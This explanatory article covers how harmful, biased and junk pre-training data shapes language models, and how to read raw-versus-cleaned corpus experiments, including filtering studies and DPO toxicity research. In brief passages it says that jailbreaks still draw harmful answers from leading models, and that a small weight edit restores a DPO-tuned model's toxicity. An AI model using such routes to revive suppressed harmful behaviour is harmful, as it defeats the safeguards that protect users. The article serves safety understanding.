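# What harmful and biased pre-training data does to a language model, and how to read comparisons of raw and cleaned corpora

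## What a model learns from an unwanted document

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on trillions of words, mostly copied from the public web, which contains abuse, prejudice, instructions for crimes, falsehoods and a lot of junk. They usually remove some of this material before training. How much the removal matters depends on whether the model would have learned from those pages as it does from the rest of its data, or treated them as noise.

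### From raw text to assistant

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network processes a document token by token, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The error is 1 bit if that probability was one half, and about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand. The average of these errors is called the loss, and the training algorithm lowers it by adjusting the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The loss doesn't depend on whether a document is decent or true, so predicting an insult well lowers it just as predicting a theorem well does.

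Pre-training yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a developer of openly released models, describes a recent base model with 501 billion parameters, pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens of text. After pre-training, many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected and usually cleaner data. Beam's midtraining used data whose correctness the developer could check, and it extended the length of text the model can handle to a million tokens.

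Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, targeted dataset, in this case good answers to users' requests. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers are scored and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Beam's safety training, for example, refusals scored well on harmful requests and badly on harmless ones.

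### Unwanted text and what developers do with it

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) sorts harmful web pages into five groups: hate and violence, ideological harm (including conspiracy theories and health disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Within each group, it separates toxic pages, which promote the harm or help someone do it (such as a guide to buying drugs on a darknet market), from topical pages, which discuss it (such as a policy debate about regulating drugs). Toxic pages made up 2.1 to 4.1% of the web corpora it examined, and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6%. A filter that removes pages by subject rather than intent can therefore discard a lot of text that a developer would want.

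Estimates of how much pre-training data is harmful depend on the definition of harm and the corpus. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used an automatic classifier to score about 500 million documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They counted documents that scored 3 or higher as harmful, and these made up 5.5% of the tokens.

Social bias is harder to count, because stereotypes usually appear in text that is mostly about something else. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) graded old books and newspapers for violence and several kinds of prejudice. They gave the lowest grade above zero to texts that imply a biased belief without stating it. Low-quality text, such as spam, boilerplate and garbled scans, harms nobody directly. The usual complaint is that it wastes computation.

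Cleaning means removing such documents, rewriting them, or labelling them. Removal is by far the most common, and Arnett and colleagues divide its tools into lists of banned web addresses, lists of banned words, and classifiers. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-language model built for mobile phones, whose developers blocked addresses known for pornography, malware, phishing or fake news, and then filtered out profanity. Word lists are crude. Arnett and colleagues found that one listed insult always referred to female dogs in a collection of historical newspapers.

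The pipeline built by Arnett and colleagues keeps mildly toxic texts but labels them with a content warning, and it rewrites the worst ones into a "detoxified" form before returning them to the corpus. Labels can also be special tokens. They report that Google marked part of PaLM 2's training data with tokens based on an automatic toxicity score.

In 2026, most of the text that cleaning removes is duplicated or judged to be low quality. Reflection AI's general English web collection contained 100.8 trillion tokens after exact copies were removed. Removing near-duplicates reduced it to 47.0 trillion, hand-tuned rules to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier to 6.7 trillion. To address harm, the company removed sexually explicit and similar material and scrubbed sensitive personal information, but left detectors for individual harms to future training runs. *When Should We Introduce Safety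 Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) similarly describes most pre-training as using simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content.

Large models tolerate a fair amount of low-quality text, and some developers prefer to adjust how often they sample documents rather than remove them. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open-source Marin project sorts its documents into 200 buckets (40 topics by five quality bands) and uses more than 1,000 small training runs to estimate how often to sample from each. Held calls some of the poorer documents "relatively low-quality but still useful", arguing that much of a model's input in use will be messy too.

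The "raw" corpus in an experiment is the text before the cleaning step under study, and it has often been through several other steps already. The cleaned corpus can still contain harmful text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four common filters over sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then ran three safety classifiers, of the kind developers use to screen a finished model's inputs and outputs, over sentences that no filter had flagged. One classifier marked 2,948 of these sentences as toxic or demeaning. But human annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters did flag. That figure comes from two annotators and 500 sentences chosen to over-represent disagreement, so it doesn't estimate the error rate over the whole web, but it is a reason not to assume that flagged text is harmful.

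### What the training objective does with a mixture

Suppose now that some bad documents get through. What should a model that minimises its loss do with them?

Let q(y) be the fraction of times that token y follows a given stretch of text in the corpus. If the model assigns probability p(y) to each token, its average loss after that text is the sum, over all tokens, of q(y) × (−log p(y)). This sum is smallest when p(y) equals q(y) for every token. Any other choice raises the loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies and is positive whenever the two differ. The best predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies of its corpus, including those its developer dislikes.

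Next, let the corpus have two sources. A share e of the documents comes from a bad source B, and the rest from a good source G. Write G(text) and B(text) for the probability that each source produces a given opening. The frequency with which a token follows that opening in the whole corpus is then

P(next token | text) = (1 − w) × G(next token | text) + w × B(next token | text)

where w is the probability that the document comes from the bad source, given the text so far. Bayes' rule supplies it:

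w = e × B(text) / ((1 − e) × G(text) + e × B(text))

Two theoretical papers use the same structure. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats each training document as the product of a hidden "concept", and derives the ideal model's output as an average over all concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) groups a model's many sources into a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. Each component has a weight before any prompt, and a prompt then shifts these weights, possibly a great deal.

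Let e be 1%. If both sources are equally likely to produce the opening, it gives no evidence about the text's origin, and w stays at 1%. If the bad source is 50 times more likely to produce it, the evidence multiplies the starting odds of 1:99 by 50, giving 50:99, or a w of about 34%. A second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise the odds to 2,500:99 and w to 96%.

Suppose the bad source continues either opening with a slur 20% of the time, and the good source does so 0.1% of the time. After the neutral opening, the mixture gives the slur a probability of about 0.3%, compared with 0.1% for a model that never saw the bad source. A small test could easily miss that gap. After the loaded opening, the probabilities are about 6.8% and 0.1%. The model has fully learned the bad source in both cases, and only the context differs.

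Cleaning lowers e. As Arnett and colleagues explain, no tool makes toxic output impossible, but each one lowers the model's prior probability of it. If a filter removes nine in ten of the bad documents, the starting odds drop from 1 to 99 to 1 to 990, and the loaded opening now raises w to about 5%. Two loaded passages in a row still raise it to 72%. An imperfect filter therefore gives considerable protection in ordinary use but much less when the context strongly suggests the bad source. Only a filter that missed nothing would set w to zero in every context, and evidence from Stranisci and colleagues suggests that the common filters miss a lot.

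### Where real models depart from the formula

The derivation describes an ideal predictor with unlimited capacity and unlimited data. Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that their model fits the training distribution exactly. Real networks can't store everything, and they can fail to learn material that makes up only a small share of the corpus.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a small model can learn almost nothing from a set of documents until they exceed a certain share of its training data. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, mixed them into ordinary web text in varying proportions, and trained small models on the result. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10 to 25% of the mixture, and its recall began to climb steadily only above 30%. Longer training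 did not help. At a 20% share, the model's accuracy stayed near zero even after it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. A model lowers its loss fastest by using capacity where each unit reduces the loss most, and the reduction from learning a source is proportional to how often that source appears. Suppose a bad source makes up 1% of the data, and a model that knew only good text would need 1 extra bit per token to encode it. Learning that source lowers the average loss by at most 0.01 bits per token. If a source's share is below some threshold, the model reduces its loss more by using the capacity elsewhere. The threshold falls as models grow, following a power law, so a large model can learn what a small one trained on the same mixture leaves out. They conclude that small trial runs may be a poor guide to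 what a large model will learn from a minor source, which is a problem for anyone who tests a filter on small models before the full run.

This probably carries over only partly to toxic text. The invented biographies are arbitrary facts, and each one separately takes up some of the model's capacity. An abusive tone is a single coarse pattern that recurs on every abusive page, so a model would probably pick it up even when such pages make up a far smaller share of the data. A rare technical recipe seems more like the biographies.

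The formula also requires sources that the model can tell apart. Xie and colleagues prove their main result under a distinguishability condition, which requires the right concept to differ from every other one by more than the noise that the prompt's odd format introduces. Abusive text usually meets a similar condition, since it differs from polite text in nearly every sentence. False text often fails to meet it, because a page that repeats a medical myth may read exactly like an accurate page up to the sentence with the error. The opening is then equally likely under both sources, so w stays at the myth's share of the pages on that subject. If 30% of such pages repeat the myth, the ideal predictor repeats it 30% of the time. A label can give the model a way to distinguish the sources.

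The formula also assumes that G stays the same whether or not the bad documents are present, which may be the most important idealisation in practice. A real network uses the same parameters for good and bad text, so training on bad text may improve or worsen its predictions on good text, and removing the bad text may also remove some useful knowledge. Theory does not determine the size or even the sign of these effects.

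### What it means to ignore a document

People who claim that models ignore bad data can mean quite different things by it.

The strong claim is that unwanted content has no effect, so models trained with and without it would behave alike in every context. This can happen, but only if the source is too rare or takes too much capacity to be worth learning, or if it adds nothing to what the rest of the corpus teaches. The 70-million-parameter model of Gu and colleagues ignored the biographies in its training data in almost this sense, at least as far as recall went.

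A weaker claim is that the content changes behaviour only in similar contexts. The mixture formula predicts this for recognisable sources. The weak and strong claims are easy to confuse because they predict almost the same results on neutral prompts. Distinguishing them requires testing with prompts that resemble the bad source.

A model may also learn the content and have it suppressed later. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many different characters during pre-training, and that post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. A shorter account, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, describes post-training as promoting knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppressing ineffective or harmful ones. If that is right, a polite assistant is weak evidence about its pre-training data, since the other characters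 may still be in the network. Minder and colleagues point to earlier findings that later fine-tuning can erode trained good behaviour, and that attackers still get harmful answers out of leading models with jailbreaks, prompts built to defeat their safeguards. Detecting suppressed content therefore requires examining the base model, or testing the finished assistant with further fine-tuning or jailbreaks.

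### The matched pair, and two ways to train on both corpora

The proper way to measure the effect of unwanted documents is to train two models that differ only in their corpus, one raw and one cleaned. If the models then differ by more than chance would explain, the cleaning caused the difference. A comparison of two companies' models is weak evidence of this effect, because they differ in size, architecture, data and post-training all at once.

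Minder and colleagues trained pairs of models that allow an unusually strict comparison, as baselines for a larger experiment. They did this at two sizes, the larger with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The "Vanilla" model trained on everything. The "Filtered" model received the same batches of documents in the same order, but the harmful documents did not count towards its loss, so training never adjusted it to predict them. Both models then went through identical post-training. Document order therefore cannot explain a difference between the two models, but the Filtered model had about 5.5% fewer tokens to learn from. Adding clean text would make the quantities equal, but then any difference could come from the added documents as well as the missing ones.

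Even a good matched pair measures the effect of a particular filter, including its mistakes. If the filter also removed harmless pages about a minority group, the result includes the effect of losing them. Training is also noisy, so two runs on the same data with different random starting points give different results. Reflection AI compares data recipes by compute efficiency, which is the computation the baseline would need to reach a given loss divided by the computation the new recipe used. It found that a change had to exceed 5% to be distinguishable from this noise. A small gap between one raw-data model and one cleaned-data model may therefore be due to chance.

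The phrase "trained on the original and the cleaned corpus" can mean two things. It can describe two matched models, one trained on each corpus, which can be compared to test whether the bad content has an influence. It can also describe a single model trained on a mixture of both, which provides no such comparison.

The effect of that mixture depends on whether cleaning removed documents or corrected them. If it removed them, combining the two corpora counts every good document twice, which dilutes the bad source but doesn't eliminate it. A bad share of 1% becomes about 0.5%, and the loaded opening from the earlier example yields a w of 20%, compared with 34% for the raw corpus alone. If cleaning corrected documents, the combined corpus contains two versions of each faulty page, identical up to the corrected sentence. The text before that sentence favours neither version, so the ideal predictor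 gives the error and the correction half the probability each, unless other documents favour one of them.

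## Web text with and without quality filters

Most cleaning targets low-quality text rather than harmful text. Developers filter for quality because it usually yields a model with better test scores. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that this holds only while computation is limited, and that with enough computation "the best data filter is no data filter".

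### Unfiltered Common Crawl against five filters

Mohri and colleagues drew a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, which they call the pool, and ran five filters over it. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the sample, and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They then trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on the pool and on its filtered versions. Because the corpus was so small, they trained the models on the same text many times, in some runs more than 100. To limit the memorising that repetition encourages, they tuned weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero.

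With little training, filtered text gave better models. But at 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the pool overtook those trained on every filtered version, given enough training. At 15 million parameters, this never happened. The 80-million-parameter model did better when trained on the small pool than on the part of it that passed RefinedWeb, a common filter less strict than DCLM-Baseline, but this advantage disappeared when the pool grew to 10 billion tokens.

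The amount of training needed for the unfiltered text to overtake RefinedWeb's selection rises steeply with the size of the pool. For a model with a billion parameters, it took about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. Total training rose from under a billion tokens to about 100 billion while the pool grew fifteenfold. Larger models needed fewer passes.

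These corpora differ in size as well as content, unlike a strict matched pair. A model trained for a given number of steps rereads a filtered corpus far more often than the pool, and 14 million tokens is very little text for a model with billions of parameters. Mohri and colleagues tried to allow for this by using 100 million tokens for the strictest filter instead, but a large enough model, trained for long enough, still did better on the pool. Even then, the pool was almost seven times larger. The experiment compares using all the text with using only the best part, which is the choice facing a developer who is running out of text. It doesn't show that a model learns as much from a poor page as from a good one.

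Their main measure was loss on held-out text. They also ran three benchmarks of fairly easy questions about everyday physics, school science and social situations. The benchmark scores were much noisier than the losses but showed roughly the same trends.

### More computation or more text

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that a filter's value depends on the computing budget for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The experiments used 128 million image–caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best-matching 10%. When training covered 128 million examples, filtering raised average accuracy across 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered pairs gave the better model. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times.

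They explain the reversal with a small change to a standard formula. A model's error after n examples is roughly

error = a × n^b + d

where a and d are positive constants and b is negative. The further b lies below zero, the faster the error falls, so b measures how useful the data is. Goyal and colleagues assume that repetition wears this usefulness away exponentially, halving b after every τ repeats. If τ were 4, an example on its ninth reading would have a quarter of its original b. Good data starts with a better b, but a strict filter leaves so little of it that the repeats come early. At some point, a mediocre example that the model has never seen is worth more than an excellent one that it has seen thirty times.

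The exact crossing point doesn't carry over to language models. CLIP learns by comparing examples with one another, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of comparisons. The researchers warn that the crossing point might come much later with a larger pool.

A strictly filtered corpus can stay useful for training a language model over many passes. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, the tenth of RefinedWeb that a text classifier scores highest. For the same total number of tokens, ten passes over the smaller corpus beat one pass over the larger at several computing budgets, but this required stronger weight decay. A model with 12.6 billion parameters averaged 0.550 on 22 tasks after one pass over DCLM-Baseline text. After ten passes over a tenth as much of that text, it averaged 0.489 with the usual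 weight decay and 0.523 with twice that setting.

Fang and colleagues let the model read the larger corpus only once, whereas Mohri and colleagues let it reread the larger corpus for as long as that helped, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Fang and colleagues also expected their own result to fail if data became much scarcer than computation, with heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline then doing worse than a couple of passes over RefinedWeb. Their experiment can't show how raw Common Crawl would have done, because RefinedWeb is itself filtered.

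Mohri and colleagues estimated when the whole of Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb by extrapolating their crossing points to a pool of 240 trillion tokens. They tied model size to training length in two ways, first at 600 tokens per parameter and then at four passes over the pool. Both gave a compute budget of about 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a training run). They estimate a run's compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, so at 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough to train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for about 40 passes over the entire archive.

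Nobody trains on that scale yet. Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pre-training runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Many leading models were trained with less compute than the largest runs. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

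The projection is shaky. Ten passes over 10 billion tokens with a billion-parameter model take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so extrapolating to 10³⁰ spans roughly nine orders of magnitude. Some of the points the projection is based on are also extrapolations, because training stopped before the pool caught up. The experiments used dense models, in which every parameter is used for every prediction, and no synthetic text. Mohri and colleagues note that good synthetic text might move the crossing to even higher compute, since it would give a developer more clean tokens to use before having to repeat data. The 10³⁰ figure is best read as a sign that the crossing is far beyond today's compute budgets, not as a date or a threshold.

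Filtering still helps at ordinary compute budgets, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to remain important wherever computation is the main constraint. *TBDFiltering* (2026) tested models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on three public corpora. Training on filtered text improved their benchmark performance by a relative 1 to 5% over training on the same corpora unfiltered. The gain is useful but modest, and it required no additional text.

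A developer who is short of text can also combine the output of several extractors, the programs that pull readable text out of each web page's code before any filtering, instead of loosening the filter. The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet* describes an experiment by researchers at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington, who ran three common extractors and then applied identical filters. Only 39% of the surviving pages came through with more than one extractor. Combining all three increased the number of tokens by up to 71% with no loss of benchmark performance, and it worked better than relaxing the filter on one extractor's output. Even "unfiltered" Common Crawl text is therefore a selection that depends on the extractor, and some extractors drop tables and code almost entirely.

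### How large models absorb junk

Mohri and colleagues also deliberately made their pool worse, adding random strings in some runs and documents with shuffled words in others. The shuffled text was up to eight times the size of the original pool. The additions hurt small models, but the researchers conclude that large models with enough training benefited from more data of any kind. A 330-million-parameter model trained on the pool plus twice as much shuffled text reached a lower average loss than one trained on the pool alone.

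It is surprising that scrambled text helps at all. One possible reason is that the models were trained repeatedly on a small corpus, and the added text made it harder to memorise. Mohri and colleagues suggest that low-quality data may act mainly in this way. Shuffled documents also keep some information, since a scrambled page about bread still has "flour" and "oven" near each other. Under either explanation, the benefit might be smaller for a developer with plenty of fresh text.

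Pure noise gives a cleaner test because it contains almost nothing to learn. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 8 billion tokens of web text. They kept all of this text and added random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the corpus. With 5% noise, loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%, and with 20% noise it rose by about 1%. Loss on the noise itself fell extremely slowly, which shows that the models learned very little about it.

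Ru and colleagues tested how noise affects accuracy on later tasks by freezing each model and training a simple classifier on top of it for four text-classification tasks. With a linear classifier, average accuracy was 71.16% for the clean model and 71.26% for the model with 20% random noise. Accuracy fell to 69.78% only when the noise was drawn from a bell curve centred on a narrow range of the vocabulary, so that it repeated the same few thousand tokens. Their warning that noise can lower accuracy by about 1.5% rests on this drop, which disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier. The random noise thus did essentially no measurable damage in these tests, though the models were small and the tasks easy.

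Their explanation assumes that gibberish and real text never share an opening, an extreme form of the distinguishability condition in Xie and colleagues' theory of mixtures.

Mohri and colleagues add an explanation of why model size matters. They study a simplified version of a network, a linear map that must pass all its inputs through r internal channels (r is called the rank of the map). The data comes from several tasks, some of which can be junk, and each task's inputs are at right angles to those of the others. If there are at least as many channels as tasks, the best map fits every task perfectly. The junk uses its own channels and doesn't worsen the fit on the other tasks. If there are too few channels, the best map keeps the strongest patterns in the data and drops the weakest. A pattern's strength depends partly on how often its task occurs, so a large amount of junk can cause the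 map to drop a useful pattern.

This matches the experiments, in which additions that hurt small models did little harm to large ones. But the right-angle assumption excludes the difficult case, which is bad text that looks like good text. A model of this kind also learns the junk and keeps it separate, so a junk input would still get a junk output.

The experiments with shuffled documents give direct evidence of this sorting. The advantage in loss of the corpus with two shuffled tokens for every ordinary one shrank toward the start of each document and disappeared at the first token. There the model has no earlier text to judge by, so the weight w of the bad source in the mixture formula equals its share of the documents, about two thirds here, and the model has to spread its probability over the openings of both kinds.

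A few tokens are enough to change this. If each further token of ordinary prose were four times as likely in an ordinary document as in a shuffled one, w would fall to about 0.2% within five tokens. Mohri and colleagues don't consider the loss on the first token meaningful, since people rarely need a language model to get that token right without a prompt.

### Odd inputs and wrong answers

All the additions so far were strange inputs. A model rarely encounters random strings in use, so what it learned about them rarely affects its answers. Mohri and colleagues expect a different result when the input is normal and the continuation is wrong. A model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital. In statistical terms, language models are robust to a shift in the distribution of inputs, but not to a shift in the distribution of outputs given an input.

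They put this into a simple formula. Imagine that a well-trained model answers a question by a weighted vote among the training examples that resemble it. Let P be the share of the vote that goes to the correct answer. Let R be the fraction of wrong examples that a filter keeps, divided by the fraction of correct ones that it keeps. After filtering, the correct answer's share is

P / (P + (1 − P) × R)

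so the filter helps only if R is below 1, that is, if it removes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Take a filter that keeps 10% of the wrong examples and 50% of the right ones, for an R of 0.2. If the raw corpus is evenly divided, the correct share rises from 50% to 83%. If the raw corpus is already 97% correct, it rises only to 99.4%. A filter that keeps 4% of the wrong examples and 2% of the right ones would reduce 97% to 94%.

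The last case can easily arise with a strict quality filter, which scores pages on how they are written and may discard most of the few pages about a rare subject. Mohri and colleagues point out that a filter that removes 99% of a corpus might remove every page relevant to a given question. A well-written page that repeats a myth would still pass. If style is unrelated to accuracy on some subject, R is 1 and the filter changes nothing.

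How often web pages contradict the truth is then an empirical matter, and the evidence in the paper is thin. The researchers took questions from four subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and searched Common Crawl for documents with matching keywords. They then had a language model, GPT-5 mini, judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. Most did neither. Supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by more than ten to one in every subject:

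| Subject | Supporting documents (average) | Refuting documents (average) |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Of the documents that took a side in the three sciences, about 6 to 8% were on the wrong side. By the voting formula, that would still leave a fair number of wrong answers. Errors by the judging model may account for some of it.

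The choice of subjects probably makes the web look more accurate than it is. The researchers picked fields with rare keywords so that searching would work, and few people write viral falsehoods about subjects like chromosome structure. Vaccines, elections and diets would be a harder test. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl contains conspiracy theories and that a model trained on all of it may pick up some inaccuracies, but they consider such content relatively infrequent. It could still be common on particular subjects.

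### What a quality filter selects

The filters in these experiments use a classifier trained to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web text, and keep the web pages it scores as most similar to the good set. For DCLM, the good set combined explanations from a Reddit forum with machine-written assistant answers. A model trained on the filtered pages should become better at predicting text like the good set.

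In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that this often doesn't happen with 350-million-parameter models. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on a school science test. But for most of the good sets they tried, loss on the good set first fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of those sets, strict filtering left the loss higher than no filtering did.

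An ideal quality classifier ranks a document by how likely it is under the good set divided by how likely it is under ordinary web text. A page can therefore score highly because it is very unlike ordinary web text, even if it isn't very typical of the good set. In effect, the filter also discards the part of the good set that looks like ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues built a good set large enough to train on directly. Training on it gave 50.1% accuracy, while using it only to select other web text gave 53.8%. They conclude that such filters are mainly useful for removing bad text in bulk, and that small "golden" corpora lack diversity.

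They also tested whether filtered text makes learning more efficient. If it does, a model trained on it should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text. Cleaner training data did have this advantage when the dirty corpora contained documents with scrambled tokens, except when the training data was perfectly clean. The results were less orderly when the text was filtered by the classifier's quality scores. Those scores seem to track style and subject, so the gains in accuracy come largely from making the corpus more like the tests. The researchers note that with perfect training, no corpus could beat the dirty one at predicting dirty text. In their experiments, cleaner data also did better in a narrower range of cases as training grew longer, which is at least consistent with Mohri and colleagues' larger claim.

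In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) reported that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. He suspected that a classifier's quality score is only a proxy for how useful text is, and that selecting too strongly for the score makes the data less useful.

These results don't justify leaving abuse or dangerous instructions in the corpus. Mohri and colleagues measured loss and benchmark accuracy, did no post-training, and did not test whether the models trained on the pool produced more slurs, stereotypes or bad advice than the others. A model can improve on both measures while producing more of such output. Their filters weren't designed to prevent it either, and a fluent racist essay may pass a quality filter that rejects a badly formatted page of recipes. The comparison therefore has little bearing on filters that target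 harm.

Filtering out a particular subject may instead have a larger effect as computation grows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing a subject from the training text made models improve more slowly on that subject as computation grew, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened.

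## Toxic text removed from a corpus, and toxic text added to one

A filter can also target toxicity directly. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently edited versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. C4 is a 2019 sample of Common Crawl that has already passed basic filters for English and readable text. The Pile combines web pages with books, academic papers, code and other sources. The researchers scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a classifier trained on comments from online forums. They then removed every document above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest.

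To find out how much toxic text a model wrote, they gave it openings to continue and scored the continuations with Perspective. To find out how well it recognised toxic text, they fine-tuned it on labelled examples and had it classify new ones. For C4, the average changes relative to the model trained on the full corpus were:

| Documents removed from C4 | Share of corpus kept | Toxic writing | Recognition of toxic text |
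|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Containing a word from a banned list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

The stricter the filter, the less toxic text the model wrote. Its ability to recognize toxic text declined little until the strictest filter, which discarded almost 40% of the corpus, and even then the decline was mostly on deliberately difficult examples. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on one set of such examples, but only from 91.1% to 90.2% on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. On the Pile, the strictest filter reduced toxic writing by 31% and recognition by 2.7%.

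The reduction also depended on the opening. With the strictest filter on C4, the toxicity score fell by about half after inoffensive openings (from 41.8 to 19.8) but only by about a third after toxic ones (from 84.6 to 55.0). The mixture formula predicts this for a filter that misses some of the bad text. Perspective was used both to select documents for removal and to score the results, so human readers may see a smaller reduction than these figures suggest.

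Toxicity filtering also made the models slightly worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects, by 2.7% on average at the strictest threshold. Longpre and colleagues note that this may be because the models had less text to train on. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests this explanation with much smaller models. Deleting the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, slightly reduced performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced it by as much, so in that experiment at least, the drop came from the smaller corpus.

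### Quality filters and toxic writing

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. It improved the models' answers to most kinds of question but increased their toxic writing by 7 to 11%, probably partly because books, which the filter rates highly, contain a lot of profanity and sex. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents also increased toxic writing, by 9.7%.

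Some of the increase is probably noise. The researchers trained each model only once, and they give two sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4. On prompts about gender, race and religion, one set has a toxicity of 3.9 and the other 3.4. The reported increase is relative to the set with the lower figure, and would be about 3 to 6% relative to the other. It is safer to conclude that a quality filter doesn't reduce toxicity than that it makes a model noticeably more toxic. The effect of the toxicity filters is far too large to dismiss as noise.

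Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text when they choose pre-training data, because other techniques can curb toxic writing after pre-training. How good this advice is depends partly on whether those techniques remove the model's capacity for toxic writing or only suppress it.

### What preference training leaves in place

Preference training is a form of post-training that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In a popular version called direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for each pair is

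loss = −log σ(β × (r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the original model. The constant β is positive, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changes inside GPT-2 medium, a model with about 355 million parameters. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is toxic. If it classifies new texts well, the activations contain information about toxicity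 in an easily readable form. Its weights also define a direction in the space of activations, from inoffensive to toxic. They trained the probe on more than half a million online comments labelled as toxic or not, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

They then looked for the parts of the network that push its activations in that direction. Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of units called neurons, and together they add the following to the activations:

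m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each vector v is fixed once training ends, while its multiplier m depends on the text. A neuron whose vector points in the toxic direction makes insults and obscenities more likely whenever its multiplier is large. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest to the probe's direction.

If such a direction controls toxic output, moving the activations in the opposite direction should make the output less toxic. Changing activations this way while a model generates text is called steering. Lee and colleagues tested steering on 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic continuations. Subtracting a multiple of the probe's direction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, with a small loss of language quality.

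DPO lowered the model's toxicity to 0.208. The training data was 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, with one toxic and one nontoxic continuation in each pair, and training needed only about 6,000 pairs. But DPO barely changed the toxic neurons' vectors or any other part of the network. Tiny changes in the earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, so the toxic neurons responded less to the same prompts. A small edit to the trained model's weights then brought its toxicity back to 0.458. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic mechanism instead of removing it.

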